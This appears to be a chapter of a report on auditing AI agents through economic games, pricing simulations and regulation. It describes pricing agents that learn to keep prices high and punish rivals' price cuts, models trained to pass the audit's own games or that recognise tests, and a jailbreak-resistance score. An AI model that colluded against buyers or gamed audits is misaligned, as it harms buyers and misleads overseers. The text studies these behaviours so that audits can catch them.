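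People contributed 9.53 tokens on average when the ban covered everyone and 7.39 when others might use AI, a fall of 22 per cent. (The paper reports 29 per cent because it divides by the lower number.) A player who gives 2.14 tokens less gains 1.3, while the other three lose 2.6 in total. In a weakest-link game, effort fell by 18 per cent, although the researchers had predicted a rise.

The players seem to have changed their view of the group. When others might use AI, players felt less close to them and thought they would consider a smaller contribution appropriate. This pessimism was only partly justified. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two models for advice on the game 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing 43 times and everything 54 times.

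The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval for the drop in contributions of about zero to 4.4 tokens. The second set of players also faced a rule that might not apply to others, and resentment at that could have lowered contributions regardless of what the exemption allowed. A third set, told that others might use a calculator, would help separate the two explanations.

If the effect is real, an audit that counts only what agents do will miss part of their influence. An agent that contributed its full 20 tokens every time would have a perfect cooperation rate, but its possible presence could still lead other people to give less. To detect this, an auditor has to include people without agents and compare what they contribute when others may have agents with what they contribute when nobody does.

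### Retraining a model on a utility function

Once a developer has chosen a standard, it can try to train a model to follow it. Lu and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, using two utility functions as standards. One counts only the player's own expected payoff. The other, called *homo moralis*, gives half the weight to that payoff and half to what the player would earn if the other player followed the same strategy. The second half is the same Kantian concern that appears in the utility function they had fitted to GPT-4o's play.

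They generated 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas for each function, with whole-number payoffs up to 100, and calculated the best strategy for each game. They assumed that others play as people did in an earlier experiment, in which 33 per cent cooperated when moving first, 28 per cent returned cooperation, and 11 per cent cooperated after a defection. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the worked solutions.

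In one training game, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other player gets 34. The second player cooperates with probability 0.28 if the first cooperated and 0.11 if the first defected. A selfish player who moves first therefore cooperates, because it expects 47.2 from cooperating (0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34) and 43.7 from defecting (0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38). A selfish player who moves second always defects, because it gets 90 instead of 81 if the first player cooperated and 38 instead of 34 if the first player defected.

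The Kantian player also cooperates first, but it returns a partner's cooperation instead of exploiting it. If both players returned cooperation, each would get 81. If both exploited it, one would get 90 and the other 34, an average of 62 for a player equally likely to be in either position. When the player gives this comparison half the weight in its decision, returning cooperation is worth 65.3 and exploiting it 56.6.

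| | GPT-4o | Selfish training: target, result | Kantian training: target, result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guilt weight** | 0.61 | 0, 0.22 | 0, 0.44 |
| **Kantian weight** | 0.05 | 0, 0.17 | 0.5, 0.41 |
| **Returned cooperation** | 98% | 0%, 0% | depends on payoffs, 89% |

Training changed play much more than a prompt did. When Lu and colleagues used a prompt to describe GPT-4o as purely self-interested, it still returned cooperation in at least 98 per cent of sessions, whatever the payoffs. The retrained Kantian model responded to payoffs. In one game, mutual cooperation paid each player 45, while exploitation paid the exploiter 90 and the partner 10, an average of 50. Exploiting a cooperative partner therefore scores higher under the Kantian function, and the retrained model returned cooperation in only 32 per cent of sessions, compared with 90 per cent for GPT-4o.

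The selfish version fits its target less well. It always cooperated when it moved first, even in that last game, where its own stated expectations implied about 28 points from cooperating and 50 from defecting. The researchers suspect that their training set contained too many games in which cooperating first was best. If so, the model learned to cooperate first more than it learned the rule that generated the examples.

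### Whether retraining changes conduct elsewhere

A developer that trains a model on the audit's games may improve the model's score without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Lu and colleagues' results in other games support this worry. A selfish player in a trust game should never return money, but the selfish version did so 55 per cent of the time. It also rejected an unequal offer in every session of an ultimatum game, even though the responder got 15 by accepting and only 10 by rejecting. When the training left out the description of the agent's character, the model returned money only 9 per cent of the time, but it still rejected the unequal offer every time.

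Chen and colleagues, who also worked on the retraining study, answer the objection with evidence from outside these games. Some of it comes from the standard two-firm pricing game, where a price index of 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The index is calculated from the average prices in the last 20 of 300 rounds. Each model played against a copy of itself in three runs.

| | GPT-4o | Selfish | Kantian |
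|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt that stresses long-run profit** | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| **Prompt that mentions the gains from undercutting** | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

The Kantian version charged the least, which is good for buyers, but its utility function implies higher prices. The function includes what a seller would earn if its rival did the same, but leaves buyers out. In the two-seller example, pricing high earns 2 less against any given rival but 4 more if both sellers make the same choice, so with equal weights a Kantian seller prices high. In the pricing game, two such sellers who looked only one period ahead would charge about 1.71, an index of 0.52. Training evidently changed the model's prices, but this result can't show that the model applied the Kantian function to a new problem. A developer who wanted low prices for the buyers' sake would have to include buyers in the utility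 function.

The other evidence comes from safety tests, where Kantian training raised GPT-4o's score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) from 0.22 to 0.84. Its accuracy on questions that invite stereotyped answers rose from 0.72 to 0.97, and its rate of factual errors didn't change. These large effects came from 400 examples about payoffs, which shows that such training can change a model's behavior outside the games.

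The improved jailbreak scores don't show that the model's treatment of partners changed in the intended way. Refusing a harmful request involves no rival and no payoff table, and the improvement might come from practice in working through problems step by step. Chen and colleagues report these scores only for the Kantian version. Testing the selfish version the same way would help, because if it resisted jailbreaks equally well, the choice of utility function could hardly explain the improvement.

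Chen and colleagues also consider a firm that adds software to recognise famous games and play them fairly. They would test the model with new payoffs and stories, looking for cooperation that stays the same when the payoffs change. This should catch a model that always cooperates, but it is less likely to catch one retrained on hundreds of payoff tables, because that model has learned to respond to payoffs within the game. To test such a model, the auditor needs a task unlike any of the training games, such as a week of simulated purchasing with logs of what the agent's suppliers and their other customers gained or lost.

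## How audit results enter purchasing, regulation and enforcement

A firm choosing between two purchasing agents can act on weaker evidence than a court deciding whether a seller broke the law, because the firm can switch agents if it chooses badly. A certificate that wrongly clears an agent misleads everyone who relies on it, and a wrong verdict against a seller punishes a company that did nothing illegal.

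| Use of the audit | What it has to establish | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparing agents before purchase** | Which candidate behaves better in the buyer's own work | The same tasks and instructions for each, and differences larger than the margins of error |
| **Retesting after an update** | Whether conduct has changed | The same test on the old and new versions |
| **Disclosure by a developer** | What the developer tested and found | Full methods and results, including failed invariance tests |
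| **Certification** | That conduct stays within a stated limit | A limit set beforehand, enough runs to detect rare failures, and proof that scores predict conduct |
| **Proof in a legal case** | What one agent did in one market, and which rule that broke | The deployed version with its prompt and logs, plus evidence for the rest of the offence |

### Buying an agent and retesting it

A buyer mostly needs a ranking of the available agents. Nobody has shown that scores in standard games predict how an agent treats suppliers, so the buyer should put most of its effort into trial runs of the actual job. Games can cover situations that a short trial rarely produces, such as a supplier that breaks a promise and later wants to resume business.

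Retesting is easier to defend because it compares an agent with its own earlier results and needs no outside benchmark. Suppose an update lowers a cooperation rate from 50 to 40 per cent. An auditor needs about 385 independent decisions from each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop. If decisions within a ten-round game have a correlation of 0.5, the auditor needs about 210 games per version. At the highest price Han and colleagues paid, both sets would cost about $14. Getting access to the old version may be harder than paying for the games, so the purchase contract should require the vendor to announce changes to the model or its standing instructions and to keep the old version running until the buyer finishes the retest.

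Purchasing can't protect people outside the deal, though. A seller who learns from an audit that a pricing agent punishes rivals' price cuts may buy the agent for that reason.

### Auditing the developer, the model and the product

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) divides auditing into three layers. A governance audit examines the developer's procedures and lines of responsibility, and requires access to its staff and internal documents. A model audit tests the model before anyone adapts it to a particular use, and the paper recommends giving the auditor about as much technical access as the developer has. An application audit examines a finished product and its effects on people, and access to the product's inputs and outputs is often enough.

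Most game audits in the research literature are model audits, done with much less access than Mökander and colleagues recommend. The results of these audits don't carry over to a product, because the vendor's instructions can completely change how the model behaves. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.1 in the standard two-firm pricing game with the two prompts that Fish and colleagues had written. The price index (0 is competitive, 1 is monopoly) averaged 0.57 with the prompt that stresses long-run profit and −0.17 with the one that mentions the gains from undercutting. A buyer could not use a certificate for DeepSeek-V3.1 to predict a product's prices, because the same certificate would cover products using either prompt.

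Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits compulsory and use application audits more selectively. Agents that bargain or set prices should be among the applications audited. They list five kinds of possible auditor: private firms, government agencies, industry bodies, non-profit organisations and international organisations. Private firms may innovate fastest, but an auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

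### What current rules require

Neither the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require tests in economic games. The EU code comes closest, but its safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. These providers may show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

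The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists propensities separately from capabilities. The propensities include "colluding" with other AI systems, "mis-coordination or conflict" with them, and lawlessness, which means acting without reasonable regard to legal duties. Signatories have to consider these as possible sources of systemic risk. But none of the four risks that the code specifies concerns markets: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

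A provider could add a market risk to its list, since the code mentions economic security as an example to consider, but it would have to argue that the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Collusive pricing does not fit that condition well, because Calvano and colleagues' programs had no language ability and the model that Tran and Yu trained to enforce high prices had only 0.6 billion parameters. A cartel of simple agents could therefore seriously harm buyers and still fall outside the code.

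The code's standards for evaluations would still improve most game audits. Providers must show internal validity, for instance through large enough samples and repeated runs under varied conditions. They must also show that results indicate how the model behaves outside the test, which may include documenting how the test differs from real use. Tests must match the expected context of use, such as the model's tools and surrounding software. Independent external evaluators must normally take part, and the provider may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission. The last rule matters for game audits because a developer that keeps the payoff tables can train on them.

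The code's rule for successor models has a gap. A provider can skip external evaluation if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks and have no known difference in propensities that would materially raise the risk. A developer that never measured cooperation in either model would know of no such difference, even if the new model cooperated half as often.

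The American state laws are narrower. California's SB 53 requires advanced AI developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and provides for incident reports and whistleblower protection, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Earlier California proposals included third-party audits, but Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the final law left them out. Outside auditors in California therefore work from what developers publish, which may be redacted to protect trade secrets.

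New York's RAISE Act also relies on a published framework, which is subject to review at least once a year (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Enforcement starts in January 2027. The duties could grow, because the law lets a new state office make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

Illinois goes further by requiring large frontier developers, from January 2028, to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the framework section of SB 315. The auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, according to DLA Piper (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version, which predates the signed law, gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of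 published documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

This is a governance audit in Mökander and colleagues' terms. The auditor checks whether the developer did what it promised in its framework about catastrophic risk. The engrossed bill limits that risk to events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as help with a weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack. The list also includes unsupervised conduct that would be theft or extortion if a person did it, so fraud on a huge scale by a bargaining agent might qualify, but ordinary overcharging would not.

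An Illinois auditor could check whether a developer ran multi-agent games if the developer had promised them in its framework, but otherwise would have no clear basis for asking. The transparency report in the same bill covers a model's release date, languages, intended uses and catastrophic-risk assessments, and a developer could complete it without mentioning how the model bargains. Developers' disclosures about bargaining are mostly voluntary. Anthropic, for example, published the prices that its stronger and weaker agents negotiated on behalf of employees.

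### Agreement and parallel prices

Competition law applies more directly to pricing agents, but it depends on whether firms agreed on prices or set them independently, which moves in a game don't reveal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and concerted practices. Two firms that each watch the other's price and independently decide to keep their own high generally break neither rule. American courts therefore look for evidence of agreement beyond the similar prices, such as messages between the firms or conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone.

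A pricing agent can carry out an agreement between two managers, or it can arrive at high prices that neither manager planned. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) notes that legal scholars think both possibilities blur the boundary between agreement and parallel conduct.

Recent legislation deals mainly with shared software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. It prohibits using these algorithms in a conspiracy and coercing others to adopt the prices they recommend. New York has restricted software that coordinates rents among landlords. Neither law seems to apply to two sellers who independently buy different agents that learn to match each other's price cuts.

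An auditor can test a pricing agent by forcing a price cut in a copy of the market and recording how the agent responds. The results could show a court that the response made undercutting unprofitable and went beyond what current profit would explain, which would help rule out the possibility that prices were high by mistake. If two managers had discussed keeping prices up, the test could also show that their software was able to enforce the arrangement. If a firm had run the test before deployment, the results would be evidence about what it knew.

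The test can't show that there was an agreement, because an agent can learn to match price cuts on its own. It could also help the defence if the agent responds to price cuts no more strongly than a seller maximising current profit would, because the agent would then look like an independent competitor, at least for the cuts tested.

The test also doesn't measure what buyers lost. In Tran and Yu's closest comparison, two trained pairs of agents overcharged customers equally, but only one pair enforced its price. A law against enforcement would apply to only that pair, whereas a law against high prices would apply to both and so would punish firms whose agents had merely failed to find a more profitable price.

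Making enforcement itself illegal would also have a drawback. Lower prices spread through a market when firms match each other's price cuts, so a firm that feared prosecution for matching might leave its own price high. The rule would have to distinguish a match that deters future cuts from one that only keeps customers, and the baseline for telling them apart is uncertain outside a simulation.

Reconstructing the agent would be difficult too. When Tran and Yu changed one sentence of GPT-5.2's prompt, the agent stopped punishing price cuts. An expert who rebuilt a seller's agent with slightly different instructions might therefore be testing an agent that behaves differently. A court would need the exact model version, prompt, notes and price history, which a firm may not have kept.

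A regression on past prices would be even weaker evidence. In Garra's markets, an agent's price fell by 0.17 for each 1.00 drop in its rival's previous price with the undercutting prompt, and by 0.08 with the long-run profit prompt. Agents followed each other more closely with the undercutting prompt, even though it produced prices below the competitive level.

### Rules tested in simulated markets

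Regulators could also change the market instead of judging the agents in it. Garra tested three such interventions. The first added a warning to the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second deducted expected damages from each firm's profit:

profit shown to the agent = gross profit − detection probability × accumulated overcharge

The detection probability rose with the average price. The agents didn't know the formula and saw only the reduced profit. The idea comes from the economist Joseph Harrington's model of cartels, in which fixed fines leave the long-run cartel price unchanged but damages lower it, because damages grow with the overcharge.

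The third intervention added a seller that picked random prices around the old competitive level. Each condition had seven runs per prompt.

| | Price index, long-run profit prompt | Price index, undercutting prompt | Runs above competitive price, long-run profit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No intervention** | 0.57 | −0.17 | 7 of 7 |
| **Warning** | 0.24 | −0.04 | 6 of 7 |
| **Expected damages** | 0.08 | −0.09 | 3 of 7 |
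| **Random seller** | −0.37 | −0.57 | 0 of 7 |

The competitive price is lower with a third seller, and the last row takes this into account.

Garra concludes that changing incentives works better than a warning. That is plausible, but the significance tests compare the two prompts within each condition, not the interventions with each other. The difference between six of seven runs above the competitive price and three of seven could easily be due to chance.

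The damages rule also relies on the exact competitive and monopoly prices, which the program had because the researcher had written the demand formula. A real authority would have to estimate them, and an error would penalise firms whose costs had risen. The rule charges firms for high prices whether or not they colluded, so it is closer to price regulation than to competition law.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested public enforcement in a market where two firms choose how much of two products to sell. The firms can collude by dividing the market, each supplying mostly one product. In one condition, the prompt contained a ban on collusion. In another, a program monitored the public sales figures and applied a published set of rules, which the researchers call a governance graph. The rules specified what triggered a warning, a fine or a suspension, and how a firm could recover its standing.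 Fines were 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and both firms received a notice of their status every round.

The researchers ran 90 markets in each condition, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and in mixed pairs. Severe market division occurred in 50 per cent of markets with no rules, 44 per cent with the written ban and 6 per cent with enforcement. Enforcement lowered the average severity in all six combinations of models. The written ban raised the average for GPT-5 Mini from 2.9 to 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 4.

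These results are better evidence that the agents responded to fines than that buyers benefited. The enforcement program penalised concentration and specialisation, which the researchers also used to measure collusion. An agent could therefore appear less collusive by spreading its sales just enough to avoid a fine. For example, one condition for relief from penalties was a concentration score of at most 0.65, where an equal split gives 0.5 and a single seller gives 1. Two firms could meet it while each kept about 77 per cent of the sales of its favoured product. Total profit fell by 16 per cent, but the researchers attribute this partly to the fines, so we can't tell from the fall how much less buyers paid.

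Firms also divide markets for innocent reasons, such as lower costs in one product. The study allows for this by comparing each market with its calculated equilibrium, but an authority could do the same only if it knew every firm's costs. Forcing one firm to sell more of its rival's product would be a check that doesn't rely on the measures that fines are based on.

### Certificates, safe harbours and insurance

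Chen, Hansen and Lu want regulators to judge agents by preferences estimated from games. In the lighter version of their proposal, a developer would disclose information about the reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. The language model would also have to pass validated behavioural benchmarks, and the developer would document tests in a simulated environment. If the model later caused harm, a court would presume the developer hadn't been negligent unless the claimant proved otherwise. A stronger version would require insurance for high-impact systems, and insurers would demand certificates from independent auditors.

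An accredited evaluator would test the model through a controlled interface, so developers wouldn't have to publish their code or training data. Bank regulators similarly run stress tests without knowing everything a bank's managers believe. Each certificate would apply to a "deployment envelope" consisting of the model version, system prompt, tools, domain and decision rights. If any of these changed, the certificate would expire or require a new test.

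The envelope is the best part of the proposal, and a buyer can write it into a contract now. The legal presumption is harder to justify because no one has yet shown that a profile estimated from games predicts conduct in deployment. Until someone does, the presumption would make injured people rebut a score that may not predict how the model behaves, and the developer would often hold the evidence they need.

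Developers may also train models specifically to pass the test, and changing the payoffs and stories may not catch a model that has learned to play payoff tables well. Chen and colleagues would treat software that detects a test like an emissions "defeat device", which makes a car run cleaner during inspection. That would deter firms from deliberately installing such software, but it would not address models that recognise tests without anyone intending it.

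The measurements are not yet consistent enough to have legal consequences. Two versions of the same research give different estimates of how envious GPT-4o is. Chen and colleagues also write that the selfish version of GPT-4o settled at monopoly pricing, but in the results from the retraining experiment its price index was 0.56 with one prompt and 0.00 with the other. An insurer would reach quite different conclusions depending on which of these results it used.

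There is no agreed pass mark either. If a regulator allowed a price index of up to 0.2, the original GPT-4o would pass with the undercutting prompt, at 0.12, and fail with the long-run profit prompt, at 0.81. For guilt or envy, people may disagree about whether a high or low score is better, since a negotiator that avoids being ahead may serve its principal badly. Chen and colleagues would leave such choices to a public safety board, which would still have to decide what the limit should be.

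A certificate would also need more runs than most studies have. Tran and Yu's test of GPT-5.2, for example, used eight markets. If an auditor sees no enforcement of high prices in 59 independent markets, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on how often it occurs is about 5 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes 299 such markets.

Insurance could help where victims know they have been harmed and can claim. It would do less about collusion, because buyers who overpay by a few per cent may never find out. The insurer would then have little reason to charge more for an agent that keeps prices high.

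### What a usable report should contain

For others to act on an audit report, it must contain enough information for them to repeat the test and recognise when the result no longer applies.

- The decision that the audit is meant to inform, whose interests count in it, and any pass mark, all fixed before the first run.
- The exact model version, standing instructions, tools, memory and sampling settings, with a list of changes that would void the result.
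- The prompts and payoffs that the program actually used, the opponents, and what the agent knew about the horizon.
- Results for each condition, with margins of error calculated from whole games or markets and a count of unreadable replies.
- The lowest and highest rates across changes of units, layout and wording.
- For pricing agents, the response to forced price cuts of several sizes, beside the response of a seller that maximises current profit.
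- How the test differed from the agent's real work, whether the agent seemed to recognise it as a test, and any evidence that the scores predict conduct.
- Who chose and paid the auditor, what access the auditor had, what the developer removed from the published version, and whether it had seen the tests before.

Anyone entitled to check the work should receive the complete logs and code, but a purchasing manager needs a shorter summary. For a fictional agent, the summary might report that it kept 91 per cent of its promises to suppliers in 200 simulated orders, give or take 4 points, and 78 per cent, give or take 6, when prices appeared in pence instead of pounds. It would also note that nobody had tested the agent with suppliers who lie, and that the figures no longer apply if the vendor changes the model or anyone edits the instructions.
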